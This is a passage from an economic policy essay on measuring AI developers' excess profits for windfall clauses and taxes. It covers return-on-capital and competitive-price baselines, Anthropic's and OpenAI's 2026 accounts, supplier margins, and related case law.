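The formula is as much a convention as the split between products, though a company can move the ownership of a model to another country more easily than it can move its customers. The baseline must also be divided, because a country that claims half of the $80 billion profit but lets the company subtract its entire $40 billion normal return will find no excess. A clause that applies to worldwide profit doesn't require dividing either the profit or the baseline between countries.

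### One year or the life of a project

Anthropic's recent results show how little profit over a short period can reveal. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although its revenue rose by 47%. It attributed the loss mainly to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations and to $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than under its long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

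Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft and must pay for them whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic typically contracts for computing power 12 to 18 months ahead. It used to buy most of it as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. Now it increasingly leases the equipment, which accountants treat more like an investment, spreading the cost over time. Its reported profit can therefore change with how it obtains computers, even if its customers and prices stay the same.

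The definition of profit can matter even more than the period. Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.3 billion, but its net loss was $104 billion. Most of the difference came from investors' loans that will turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss of $94.3 billion, though no cash left the company. The 2020 windfall clause uses profit before income taxes, so it would count that loss. If investors became more confident of a future windfall and the company's value rose, the resulting loss could make the company appear further from one.

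Measuring profit over a longer period deals with some of these problems. If the example developer loses $60 billion one year and earns $140 billion the next, $100 billion of the second year's profit counts as excess under an annual charge with a $40 billion baseline. Over both years together, its $80 billion profit equals the baseline. Measuring over the whole life of a project would be fairer still, but nobody knows the result until the project ends, and people who lose their jobs to AI need money sooner. Governments can compromise by charging each year while letting companies subtract earlier losses, with interest, from later profits.

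### Following a dollar through the supply chain

Anthropic's spending on computing power is revenue for its suppliers, and some suppliers kept most of their revenue as profit in their latest quarterly results. NVIDIA, which designs most of the leading AI chips, reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. The Korean memory chip maker SK hynix had a margin of 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

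| Company | Place in the chain | Operating margin, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Memory chips | 80% |
| Nvidia (quarter to 25 October) | AI chips | 67% |
| AWS | Cloud computing | 39% |
| Anthropic | AI models | −3% |

Imagine that a customer pays an AI developer $1. The developer passes 60 cents to a cloud provider, spends 35 cents on staff and everything else, and keeps 5 cents. A cloud provider with AWS's margin keeps 23 of its 60 cents and spends, say, 25 cents on chips. A chip maker with Nvidia's margin keeps 17 of those 25 cents and spends 4 cents on memory, of which a supplier with SK hynix's margin keeps 3. The suppliers have made 43 cents of profit and the developer 5. (The margins are real, but the division of the spending is invented.)

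Not all of the 43 cents is rent. Operating margins leave out the cost of capital, which is high for cloud providers. Amazon's cash outflows exceeded its inflows by $42.4 billion over the year to September, mainly because of its investment in AI infrastructure. SK hynix's profit looks more like the result of a shortage. Its revenue more than quadrupled in a year, and its margin was about 47% a year earlier, judging by the growth rates Nam reports. Memory factories cannot expand that fast, so most of the increase probably came from higher prices. The company expects the shortage to last through 2030.

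Some of the gain may go to staff. Korinek and Vipra argue that higher salaries cannot quickly produce more AI experts, because expertise takes years to acquire. If a researcher would have taken the job for $500,000 and gets $5 million, the other $4.5 million is rent. The developer deducts it as a cost, but an ordinary income tax can still reach it. Anthropic's accounts give only a rough indication of the amounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's third-quarter margin was 15% excluding share-based pay and the donation match. That implies adjustments of about $3.1 billion, with roughly $1.1 billion left for share-based pay after subtracting the donations. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that pay is rent.

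Suppose that 50 cents of the example developer's $2 serving cost is a supplier's monopoly margin. On 40 billion task-hours, this is $20 billion a year of rent that the developer records as a cost. The developer's own excess over a 10% return is still $40 billion, but the developer and supplier together earn $60 billion more than they needed.

If the developer bought this supplier, the group's marginal cost would be $1.50. It would maximize profit by selling 42.5 billion task-hours at $5.75, for an operating margin of $180.6 billion. The two companies made $180 billion separately, so the merger would add only $0.6 billion of profit, and customers would pay 25 cents less per task-hour. But if the measure covers only the developer and its subsidiaries, measured excess profit would rise by about $20 billion, leaving aside what the developer paid for the supplier.

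A legislature could instead refuse to let the developer deduct the supplier's 50 cents. The developer would then owe tax on $20 billion that it had already paid to the supplier. Taxing the supplier makes more sense, but the law would have to cover chips and cloud computing as well as models. A country cannot easily tax a supplier that is abroad.

Suppliers that are also investors make the boundary harder to enforce. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also finance it and sell it computing power. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each company or earns through each marketplace. If a windfall tax covered developers but not cloud providers, a cloud provider that owned shares in a developer could gain by charging it more for computing power and accepting a smaller profit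 on the shares. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but a tax office could not check without the contracts.

### A capability the company keeps for itself

A developer may earn the most from a system that it never sells. Suppose the example developer makes another 10 billion task-hours and uses them for its own drug research. Its accounts show $20 billion of serving cost and no revenue for this work. The work is worth $60 billion at the $6 per task-hour that customers pay. But if the company had sold those task-hours too, the price would have fallen to $5 for everyone and its revenue would have risen by only $10 billion. If it kept the whole system for itself, there would be no customer price from which to estimate the work's value.

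The gain appears elsewhere, perhaps years later, as profit from a new drug or an investment fund. Consolidated accounts include the drug profit if the group owns the drug business, but a measure limited to AI sales does not. Neither includes the fund's profit if the founders own the fund personally.

The company can also use AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Such work brings in no money at first, but investors may value the company more highly immediately. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that one investor raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's operating profit that quarter was less than $1 billion.

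O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing a clause on the company's market value instead, because executives cannot push it down without upsetting shareholders. They concede that a company might then have to pay while it has no profit. They also suggest that it could pay in new shares, which would spare its cash but reduce the existing shareholders' stake. Market value is a forecast, though, so a company may pay on profits it never earns.

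### Selling the AI before it pays

A company bound by a clause could also sell its AI to a company that is not, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this would not pay. In their example, an imaginary XYZ Corp. owns AI assets worth $3 trillion, and the clause will take two-thirds of that value. The shareholders can expect $1 trillion if the company keeps the assets. The sale price counts as profit, so the clause would take two-thirds of that as well, and the shareholders would lose money on any sale below $3 trillion. Directors who accepted less would breach their duty to the shareholders.

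The argument works when the buyer is unrelated to the seller and everyone already knows what the assets are worth. Rising brackets strengthen it. A company that earns $1.2 trillion every year owes $10.8 billion a year under the illustrative clause, and those payments are together worth $108 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. If it sells the business for $12 trillion, the profit from the sale falls in a single year and it owes about $2.2 trillion.

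But the company can sell its assets before any windfall arrives. Suppose XYZ's assets have a 1% chance of being worth $3 trillion and are otherwise worthless. A buyer that cares only about the average outcome would pay $30 billion. This is far below 0.1% of GWP, so if XYZ has little other profit, it owes nothing under the clause and its shareholders keep the full $30 billion. If XYZ keeps the assets, its shareholders have a 1% chance of receiving $1 trillion, an expected value of only $10 billion. Selling triples their expected payoff, and any windfall then goes to a buyer that hasn't agreed to share it.

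The argument also fails if the same people own both companies. They could have XYZ sell its $3 trillion of assets to the other company for $300 billion. The clause would take $200 billion, leaving the owners with $2.8 trillion instead of $1 trillion. Extending the clause to affiliates would stop this if one group of owners controls both companies, and a court might undo a sale at such a low price. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that other ways around the clause probably remain.

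A clause could close the early route by allowing a company to sell its models only to a buyer that accepts the same obligation. Buyers would then pay less, which is a cost to the company when it signs. Such a rule is less necessary under a windfall tax, which also covers the buyer unless the buyer is in another country.

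## Setting the baseline by a normal return on capital

With a return-on-capital baseline,

excess profit = operating profit − (required return × invested capital).

For the example developer, this is $80 billion − (10% × $400 billion), or $40 billion. For a real company, someone has to decide what counts as capital, what that capital is worth and what return investors required. Each decision can change the answer by tens of billions of dollars.

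Operating profit is profit before interest, so invested capital has to include borrowed money. Suppose the developer had borrowed $100 billion of its $400 billion at 6%, and its shareholders required 11.3% on the rest. The lenders would need $6 billion a year and the shareholders $34 billion. The total, $40 billion, is 10% of the invested capital, and this rate is the company's average cost of capital. If a law let the company deduct its interest and also allowed it 10% on the full $400 billion, it would count the lenders' $6 billion twice.

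### Research as capital

Accountants record a data center as an asset and write it off over several years. But they usually treat research as an expense in the year it happens, so it never appears as capital.

Suppose the developer had spent $300 billion of its $400 billion on research and recorded all of that research spending as an expense before its first sale. Its booked capital would then be only $100 billion. Depreciation would fall from $80 billion a year to $20 billion, so profit would rise to $140 billion. The normal return would fall to $10 billion, and the measured excess would be $130 billion instead of $40 billion, even though customers pay the same price and investors have put in the same money.

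Some existing rules have this problem. Under Pillar Two, the global minimum tax that countries negotiated through the OECD, the profits treated as normal in 2022 were 8% of tangible assets plus 10% of payroll costs, according to the Tax Justice Network (2022). If the developer's booked $100 billion were all buildings and equipment, its normal profit would be $8 billion plus 10% of its current payroll costs. The salaries it paid researchers in earlier years would not count.

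A windfall tax could treat research as capital, but then someone has to decide how long the research stays useful. Writing it off over five years gives the original $40 billion of excess. Writing it off over three years raises the yearly write-off for research to $100 billion. With another $20 billion written off for data centers, that leaves a profit of $40 billion and no excess. The excess then jumps in the fourth year, when there is no research left to write off. *Taxing Excessive Profits* (Lusiani and Regmi, 2025), a design for an American tax from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, also warns that companies can easily manipulate what they report as research spending.

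### What accounting returns reveal

Even without the research problem, capital shrinks on the books as a company writes it off. Suppose the developer invests nothing more, earns its $160 billion operating margin for five years, and then has to scrap the system.

| Year | Capital at start of year | Profit | Accounting return | Normal return at 10% | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400bn | $80bn | 20% | $40bn | $40bn |
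| 2 | $320bn | $80bn | 25% | $32bn | $48bn |
| 3 | $240bn | $80bn | 33% | $24bn | $56bn |
| 4 | $160bn | $80bn | 50% | $16bn | $64bn |
| 5 | $80bn | $80bn | 100% | $8bn | $72bn |

The economic return on a project is the yearly rate at which its income just repays the investment with interest. An investment of $400 billion that brings in $160 billion a year for five years has an economic return of about 29%. Its accounting return starts well below that figure and ends far above it, although the income is the same every year.

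Franklin Fisher, who had testified for IBM, thought this problem undermined much of antitrust economics. In *On the Misuse of Accounting Rates of Return to Infer Monopoly Profits*, Fisher and McGowan (1983) imagined firms that repeatedly made the same investment, with an economic return of 15%, and calculated the return their accountants would report. The reported return depended on how fast the firm was growing and how it wrote off its assets, and in one set of examples it was wrong by as much as 10.9 percentage points. Fisher and McGowan concluded that accounting returns cannot be used to tell which firms are more profitable in the economic sense, let alone which are monopolies.

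Two economists at the Federal Trade Commission, Long and Ravenscraft (1983), replied in *The Usefulness of Accounting Profit Data* that the examples were extreme. They pointed out that the 15% return used in the examples was what American manufacturers earned on shareholders' equity, whereas the examples measured returns on total assets, which were 7.8%. With that figure, the largest error in the same set of examples fell to 3.9 points, or to 1.8 points if firms wrote off equal amounts each year, as large manufacturers did for about 80% of their assets. Long and Ravenscraft also cited earlier work by Thomas Stauffer on nine industries where accounting was likely to mislead. Even there, the correlation between accounting and economic returns was 0.79.

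They were probably right about manufacturing in the 1970s, but that is only mildly reassuring about AI. One exception they named was pharmaceuticals, where companies spend heavily on research years before they sell anything. AI developers have more in common with drug companies than with a typical manufacturer of that time.

Long and Ravenscraft thought profit as a share of sales was a better guide to monopoly power, because in theory it is related to the Lerner index. Fisher objected to that measure too, in *On the misuse of the profits-sales ratio to infer monopoly power* (1985). The example developer's profit is a third of its sales, while its Lerner index is two-thirds. Depreciation accounts for the gap, because it reduces profit but isn't part of marginal cost.

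A windfall tax can avoid some of this trouble because it only has to get the total excess right over the life of the project, not the rate of return in each year. At a 10% discount rate, the five yearly excesses in the table are together worth $206.5 billion at the start. This equals the project's value above cost, since its income is worth $606.5 billion at the start and the project costs $400 billion. The two figures match for any write-off schedule, as long as the company is allowed a 10% return on whatever it has not yet written off.

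The method still works if the company expenses its $300 billion of research immediately, provided it can carry the loss forward with 10% interest. The company would then have no taxable excess for two years, and $37 billion, $136 billion and $138 billion in the next three. The present value of those amounts at the start is again $206.5 billion.

So the accounting method mostly affects when the company pays, provided the charge covers the project from the beginning and the company survives to use its losses. If a legislature acts after the research is finished, companies will have already expensed it, and they will be charged on the $130 billion excess unless the law lets them count their old research spending.

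### Choosing the required return

The simplest candidate for the required return is the interest rate on government bonds. Anyone can look it up, and no company can influence it. But few investors would put money into an AI company for that return. Reynolds and Neubig (2016) add, in the OECD working paper *Distinguishing between "normal" and "excess" returns for tax policy*, that bond rates move for reasons unrelated to any company's investments. Australia's ten-year rate rose from 6.6% to 10.9% in six months of 1994 and had fallen to 5.2% by 1998. The 1994 rise would have added $17 billion a year to a baseline calculated on $400 billion of capital.

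A company's average cost of capital is closer to the return investors want, but harder to observe. The interest on its debt is in its accounts, while the return its shareholders require has to be estimated from share prices or similar companies. The estimate is also a single figure for the whole company, though investors would require a higher return on a developer's risky research program than on its safe data center.

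The third candidate is the hurdle rate, the minimum return that managers demand before they approve a project. It is the candidate most closely tied to the investment decisions that a tax might distort. In the 1980s Lawrence Summers asked America's largest companies what rates they used, and Reynolds and Neubig report that the 95 that replied gave rates from 8% to 30%, with a median of 15%. That range makes it hard to choose one rate for all companies. And if a company's own hurdle rate determined its tax, the company would have an incentive to report a high one.

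| Required return | Excess if research counts as capital | Excess if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (a safe return) | $68bn | $137bn |
| 10% (the developer's cost of capital) | $40bn | $130bn |
| 15% (the median hurdle rate) | $20bn | $125bn |
| 20% | $0 | $120bn |

The rate matters a great deal in the middle column but very little in the last, where hardly any capital is left to multiply it by. For companies that do a lot of research, legislators should probably spend more time defining capital than choosing a rate.

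Lusiani and Regmi include a reward for risk in the normal return but want it to be modest. American law at the time treated 10% of the value of tangible property as a normal return on some foreign income, a rate they call "arguably far too high". They concede that a single rate can favor some industries over others. They also consider using the amount of income as the threshold, which avoids measuring capital but would also tax large companies with thin margins.

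Graduated rates make a mistake less costly. *A Progressive Excess Profits Tax for the European Union* (Heck, Rabensteiner and Tippet, 2023) proposes an additional tax of 20% on profits between a 10% and a 15% return, and 40% on profits above that. The example developer earns 20% on its $400 billion, so it would owe $12 billion, with $4 billion from the first band and $8 billion from the second. If its research didn't count as capital, it would owe $51 billion. Angola has long used bands for oil. In a typical contract, the government's share of the profit rises from 25% when the project's return is below 15% to 85% when it is above 40%.

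### Padding the capital

An allowed return that differs from the required return also changes what companies build. Suppose a developer already pays the charge, and is considering a new data center that would earn a return of r. Call the rate of the charge t, the allowed return s and the return its investors require k. After the charge, the data center earns

r − t(r − s),

and the developer will build it if this is at least k. The lowest acceptable return before the charge is therefore

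r = (k − ts) / (1 − t).

With a required return of 10% and a 50% charge, the formula gives the following results.

| Allowed return | Lowest return at which the developer builds |
|---|---|
| 6% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 5% |

If the allowed return is too low, the developer rejects data centers worth building. If it is too high, the developer builds data centers that aren't worth building, because each extra dollar of capital shelters some profit made elsewhere. A higher charge makes this worse. With an 80% charge and an allowed return of 15%, the developer would accept a data center that lost 10% of its cost every year.

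Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described the same incentive in 1962 for regulated monopolies such as telephone companies. American regulators let these companies earn up to a set percentage on their capital. Averch and Johnson showed that if the percentage is above the cost of capital, a company will use more equipment and less labor than would minimize the cost of providing the service. The incentive is strong because a cap on returns works like a 100% charge on everything above it.

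Reynolds and Neubig point out that a single national rate will be too high for some companies and too low for others. A large manufacturer that can raise money cheaply may invest too much, while a start-up whose investors require a much higher return may not invest at all. In AI, this would favor established cloud companies over new developers, the opposite of what someone worried about concentration would want.

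The United States used an allowed return in both world wars. According to the Tax Foundation, some seventeen countries had taken up taxing war profits by 1917, and they measured normal earnings either by a company's average profit in selected earlier years or by a set return on invested capital. The American tax of the Second World War offered both methods. From 1942, the capital-based credit (the profit exempt from the tax) was 8% of the first $5 million of invested capital, falling in steps to 5% of anything above $200 million. Under that schedule, about $20 billion of the example developer's profit would be normal and $60 billion would be excess.

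Companies could pick whichever method gave them the smaller tax. Carl Shoup, a tax economist writing during the war, observed that because of this choice, the tax could not be justified as a tax on profits beyond what a firm needed to keep producing. It was aimed at profits due to the war. A company that had earned monopoly profits throughout the 1930s could choose the earnings method and keep earning them almost free of the tax, while a company with a lot of capital and poor earnings before the war could choose the capital method. A similar choice for AI companies would mostly help those that were already very profitable.

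### Taxing rent without estimating the required return

A cash-flow tax lets a company deduct its whole investment at once. This leaves no capital on the books, so the government doesn't have to value capital or set a required return. With a 50% tax and full refunds, the government would pay $200 billion of the example developer's $400 billion investment, then collect $80 billion of its $160 billion margin each year. Investors would still earn about 29% a year over the five years.

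The government doesn't need to know that investors required a 10% return. If the project had earned exactly 10%, the government would have earned 10% on its $200 billion, the same return as an ordinary investor. The tax is worth something to the government only when the project earns more than 10%.

Economists can also use this idea to measure rent. Power and Frerick (2016) did so in *Have Excess Returns to Corporations Been Increasing Over Time?*, the US Treasury study behind the falling share of normal returns mentioned earlier. They compared the existing corporate tax base with one in which companies deduct investment immediately. The difference approximates the normal return. The method works better for the whole economy than for a single company, whose investment may jump from one year to the next.

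E. Cary Brown analyzed the tax in 1948, but Reynolds and Neubig note that no government has adopted it in its pure form, because governments are reluctant to pay cash refunds. In the 1970s Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies-Ross proposed a resource rent tax, which lets companies carry losses forward with interest instead of receiving refunds, so the government again has to choose a rate. Australia's version for petroleum used the government's long-term borrowing rate plus 5 percentage points, and took 40% of a project's earnings above that. Ben Smith argued in 1999 that no such tax can be neutral for every project, since the tax office would have to know as much about each one as its investors do.

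An allowance for corporate equity works more like an ordinary profits tax. The company writes off its investment gradually and also deducts a notional return each year on the shareholders' money still tied up in it. The allowance needs a stated rate, but in theory the government bond rate is enough, even for a very risky company, because the rate only has to compensate the company for waiting for its deductions. If the company is certain to receive them, they are as safe as a government bond.

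If government bonds pay 3%, the example developer deducts $80 billion of depreciation plus 3% of $400 billion in the first year, for a total of $92 billion. Its deductions then fall gradually to $82.4 billion in the fifth year. Discounted at 3%, the five deductions are worth $400 billion, the same as deducting everything on the first day.

Summers found, however, that companies discounted future tax deductions at the same high rates as their other income. If the developer's managers use 10%, the five deductions are worth only $332 billion to them, and the tax discourages investment after all. Using such a high rate would be a mistake if the deductions were certain. But a new AI company can't be sure it will have profits to deduct them from, so a higher rate is reasonable in its case. In a proposal for Australia, Peter Sørensen and Shane Johnson suggested the average corporate bond rate as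 a rough correction when governments do not fully compensate losses.

In practice, countries with such an allowance have set the rate themselves. Italy allowed 3% in 2011 and 4.75% by 2016. Belgium allowed 4.473% in 2009 but later capped the rate at 3%, and it had fallen to 2.63% by 2015.

### Paying for the projects that fail

Everything so far assumes that the example developer's project was bound to succeed. Suppose instead that such a project succeeds three times in four, and that a failed one earns nothing. Investors still need $120 billion of operating margin in the representative year to cover depreciation and the cost of capital. To average that over successes and failures, a success has to bring in

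$120 billion ÷ 0.75 = $160 billion.

The developer earns exactly that. The $40 billion that looked like excess only makes up for the one project in four that failed, and its investors get 10% on average.

A 50% charge on the supposed excess takes $20 billion from a successful project and leaves $140 billion. At the outset, the expected margin is three-quarters of that, or $105 billion. This is less than the $120 billion cost, so investors who anticipated the charge would not start the project.

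The reward for risk in the 10% required return does not cover this, because it applies to the average of good and bad outcomes, while a successful company's accounts show only the good one.

| Chance of success | Accounting return a successful project needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 100% |

This may be one reason the hurdle rates in Summers's survey were so high. Managers who know that some of their projects will disappoint can allow for it by requiring a higher return from all of them.

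One remedy is to refund losses at the same rate as the charge. If the project fails, its margin is zero, $120 billion less than investors needed, and the government pays them half of that shortfall, $60 billion. The government then has a three-in-four chance of receiving $20 billion and a one-in-four chance of paying $60 billion. On average it collects nothing, because there was no rent to tax. The expected margin is still $120 billion, so investors go ahead.

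If the project had a 90% chance of success, the expected margin would be $144 billion, of which $24 billion would be rent. A 50% charge with refunds would take $12 billion of this rent on average. Without refunds it would take $18 billion, or 75% of the rent. The project would still go ahead, but with much less room for error in the baseline.

Norway comes closest to giving such refunds. In 2016 it taxed oil companies' profits at 25% and their resource rents at an additional 53%, and it refunded negative rents. Reynolds and Neubig judge that this raised considerable revenue without apparent harm to the oil industry. Norway had an advantage, though, because a tax office can check whether a company has drilled a well. It would be harder to tell an honest failure in AI research from a project that never had a chance.

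Refunds are also hard to defend politically. The government would pay $60 billion to the owners of a system that didn't work, perhaps in a year when many AI companies were failing and its other revenue was falling. Carrying losses forward costs less but doesn't help a company that has closed. Sørensen and Johnson suggested letting companies set their losses against other taxes, such as the income tax they withhold from employees, but this helps only up to the amount of those taxes.

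A large company with other taxable excess automatically gets something close to a refund, because the failed project reduces the tax it owes on the rest. A start-up with only one project gets no such relief. It could sell itself to a profitable company that can use the losses, but Lusiani and Regmi want to block purchases made mainly for that purpose because they would increase concentration.

Instead of paying refunds, a legislature could raise the allowed return. At 20%, the example developer has no excess profit, which is right if its chance of success was 75%. If success was practically certain, the same rate exempts $40 billion a year of rent. The accounts don't show the original chance of success, and the company will say it was low. Investors' forecasts from before the outcome would be better evidence, but they would stop being reliable once companies knew a tax depended on them.

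### The leading developers' accounts in 2026

A baseline set by a normal return on capital would not raise much money from the leading AI developers yet. A company with an operating loss has no excess profit, whatever return the baseline allows. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. The loss excludes another $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

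Anthropic also made an operating loss that quarter. Its $974 million profit in the previous quarter was equivalent to $3.9 billion a year, which would have exceeded a 10% required return only if its invested capital was below $39 billion. Its adjusted margin of 15% for the third quarter is equivalent to about $10 billion of profit a year, which would raise that threshold to about $100 billion. However, the adjusted figure leaves out pay in shares, which is a cost to shareholders.

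The definition of capital could matter a lot for Anthropic. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If a large part of that were its own cash and counted as invested capital, a 10% return on the cash alone could exceed the adjusted profit. Cash that isn't used in the business probably shouldn't count, since operating profit excludes the interest it earns.

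Rijo notes that Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Ten percent of that would be $90 billion a year, more than the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Most of the equipment isn't in use yet, and the suppliers will have financed some of it, so a sensible rule would count a lease only when the equipment arrives. Even then, a company could raise its baseline by leasing computers it would otherwise have paid for by the hour.

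Counting capital at market value would protect the developers for much longer. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, and Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its public share sale, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). With a normal return of 10%, Anthropic could earn $140 billion a year before any profit counted as excess. Expected profits would raise the baseline, as they did in the $800 billion sale of the example developer.

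At present, a tax with full refunds would cost the government money. At a rate of 50%, the government would have owed OpenAI more than $5 billion for the third quarter alone, even before allowing for a normal return on the company's capital. It would get this money back only if OpenAI later earned enough. Without refunds, the government would pay nothing now, but it would take a share of later profits without having shared the losses.

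## Setting the baseline by a competitive price

A competitive-price baseline starts from what customers paid rather than from what investors put in. It measures the overcharge:

overcharge = (actual price − counterfactual price) × quantity sold.

If the example developer would have charged $4 under competition, its overcharge is ($6 − $4) × 40 billion task-hours, or $80 billion.

The overcharge can exceed excess profit, because waste lowers a company's profit without lowering its price. Suppose the developer's managers spend another $40 billion a year on lavish offices and pet projects. Accounting profit falls from $80 billion to $40 billion, the normal return, leaving no excess profit. Customers still pay $6, and the overcharge is still $80 billion. The monopolist would owe nothing under a charge on excess profit, but under a charge on the overcharge it would owe a share of money it has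 already spent.

The formula also leaves out customers who were put off by the price. At $4, customers would buy another 20 billion task-hours, each worth between $4 and $6 to them. They lose $20 billion in total by going without them. The developer never receives this value, so no charge can recover it.

### Marginal cost

The lowest candidate for the counterfactual price is marginal cost, which is the price under perfect competition. Magalhães and De Lillo note in their article on windfall taxes that rents should be zero under perfect competition. If the counterfactual price is $2, the example developer's overcharge is $4 × 40 billion, or $160 billion, which is its whole operating margin.

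But the developer could not survive at that price. Customers would buy 80 billion task-hours for $160 billion, which is also what it would cost to serve them. That would leave nothing for the $120 billion a year the developer needs to cover depreciation and its investors' return. Selling more would not help, since each sale would bring in only what it cost to serve.

Textbooks avoid this problem by assuming that average cost eventually rises as a firm grows, so that one price can equal both marginal and average cost. The developer's average cost keeps falling. With Q in billions of task-hours, it is

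average cost = 2 + 120/Q dollars.

This gives $5 at 40 billion task-hours, $4 at 60 billion and $3.50 at 80 billion, and it never falls to $2. Any business that spends heavily on development and little on serving customers has the same problem. Society could have both the system and the $2 price only if someone else, such as a government, paid for the development.

Marginal cost can also be hard to measure. Analysts usually estimate it from company accounts as the average cost of serving a customer, but this estimate is too low when computing power is scarce. In 2026, Anthropic paid significantly more for computing power bought at short notice than under its long-term contracts, so its last customers probably cost more to serve than its average customer.

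The Lerner index is the same gap divided by the price, or two-thirds for the example developer. For a monopolist that maximizes its profit, the index also equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the developer raised its $6 price by 1%, or 6 cents, its sales would fall by 0.6 billion task-hours, or 1.5%. The elasticity is therefore 1.5, and the index is 1/1.5, or two-thirds.

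An economist who cannot see a company's costs can therefore work them out from its customers' behavior:

marginal cost = price × (1 − 1/elasticity).

Small errors in the elasticity can change the result considerably, though. If the economist estimates an elasticity of 2 instead of 1.5, marginal cost appears to be $3 and the estimated overcharge falls from $160 billion to $120 billion. The formula also assumes that the developer is charging the most profitable price. If the developer charged only $5 to win customers early, demand at that price would have an elasticity of 1, and the formula would give a marginal cost of zero.

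An index of zero is the wrong target for such a company, because even at $4, where the developer just covers its costs, the index is (4 − 2)/4, or 0.5.

### Average cost

To find the lowest price that covers all costs, including the normal return, set the operating margin equal to the $120 billion the developer needs:

(price − 2) × Q = 120.

Replacing the price with 10 − Q/10 and rearranging gives

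Q² − 80Q + 1,200 = 0,

which has two solutions. The developer breaks even selling 20 billion task-hours at $8, or 60 billion at $4. Competition would lead to the lower price. If the developer charged more than $4, a rival with the same costs could undercut it slightly, take all its customers and still make money. With $4 as the counterfactual price, the overcharge is $80 billion.

Another version uses the developer's average cost at its actual output, which is $5. The overcharge is then $40 billion, the same as the developer's excess profit over a 10% return. The two figures always match because this version is the return-on-capital baseline expressed per task-hour.

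Competition would push the price below $5, however. At $5, customers would buy 50 billion task-hours, which would lower average cost to $4.40. At $4.40, they would buy 56 billion, which would lower average cost to $4.14, and so on until the price reached $4.

The $80 billion figure therefore includes $40 billion that the developer never earned as excess profit. Customers would have saved that $40 billion because a larger volume of sales would have lowered the development cost per unit. Customers suing for damages have a good case for the full $80 billion. But a tax that took all of it would leave the developer with no profit, when its investors required $40 billion. A 50% tax on the $80 billion would leave the required amount.

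| Counterfactual price | Where it comes from | Overcharge | Accounting profit left if a charge took all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Marginal cost | $160bn | −$80bn |
| $4 | Lowest price that covers all costs | $80bn | $0 |
| $5 | Average cost at actual output | $40bn | $40bn |
| $6 | Lowest price that covers all costs when one such project in four fails | $0 | $80bn |

The last row uses the earlier example in which a success has to bring in $160 billion a year to make up for the failures. Only the monopoly price of $6 brings in that much, so it is also the lowest price at which anyone would have built the system.

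Both average-cost versions need the company's full accounts and a required return, so they raise the same arguments again about what counts as capital. They can also reward waste. The $40 billion of offices and pet projects would raise average cost at actual output to $6, and the overcharge would disappear. Regulators of water and electricity companies can estimate what an efficient company would have spent, but that is difficult when only one company has ever built the product.

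### Prices from other markets, other years and models

Drafters can avoid some of these arguments by looking at prices instead of costs. Suppose the example developer also sells in a country where it has a strong rival, and charges $4.50 there. If $4.50 is taken as the competitive price, the overcharge at home is $1.50 × 40 billion, or $60 billion. This method needs much less data, but the two markets have to be alike. If electricity is cheaper abroad, part of the $1.50 comes from the difference in costs. And if the foreign rival also has market power, $4.50 is above the competitive price.

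Comparing prices in the same country before and after a rival enters can mislead, because costs may also change between the two dates. Suppose a rival arrives and the price at home falls from $6 to $4.50, while better chips cut the marginal cost of serving from $2 to $1.50. The developer would have lowered its price to $5.75 even without the rival, because its most profitable price falls by half as much as its marginal cost. Competition therefore accounts for only $1.25 of the drop, and the overcharge in the earlier year is $50 billion rather than $60 billion. AI costs fall quickly, so this method will tend to overstate the effect of competition unless it adjusts for them.

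The remaining option is to simulate competition. An economist estimates how customers respond to prices, assumes how many rivals there are and how they behave, and calculates the resulting price. This works even if the company has never had a competitor, and the economist can model two developers in a market that could support only one. The risk is that the economist's choice of assumptions determines the calculated price.

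### Finding a competitive price in court

Competition courts already have to make such comparisons. In the European Union, and still in Britain, a dominant company breaks the law if it charges unfair prices. The leading case is *United Brands*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1978 and which concerned the price of bananas. It set a test in two parts:

1. Is the difference between the company's costs and its price excessive?
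2. If so, is the price unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products?

The court said an excessive price is one with "no reasonable relation to the economic value of the product supplied". In 2020 the English Court of Appeal suggested measuring economic value by what customers would pay in a market with effective competition. The judges meant ordinary, workable competition, which need not push the price down to marginal cost. Economic value can't be whatever customers will pay in any market, because then every monopoly price would be fair.

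In October 2025 Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal had to estimate a competitive price. Rachael Kent, an academic, had sued Apple on behalf of about 36 million App Store users over the commission, usually 30%, that Apple takes from app makers' sales. The tribunal held in *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025) that Apple had illegally shut out rival app stores and payment services, and that its commission was excessive and unfair.

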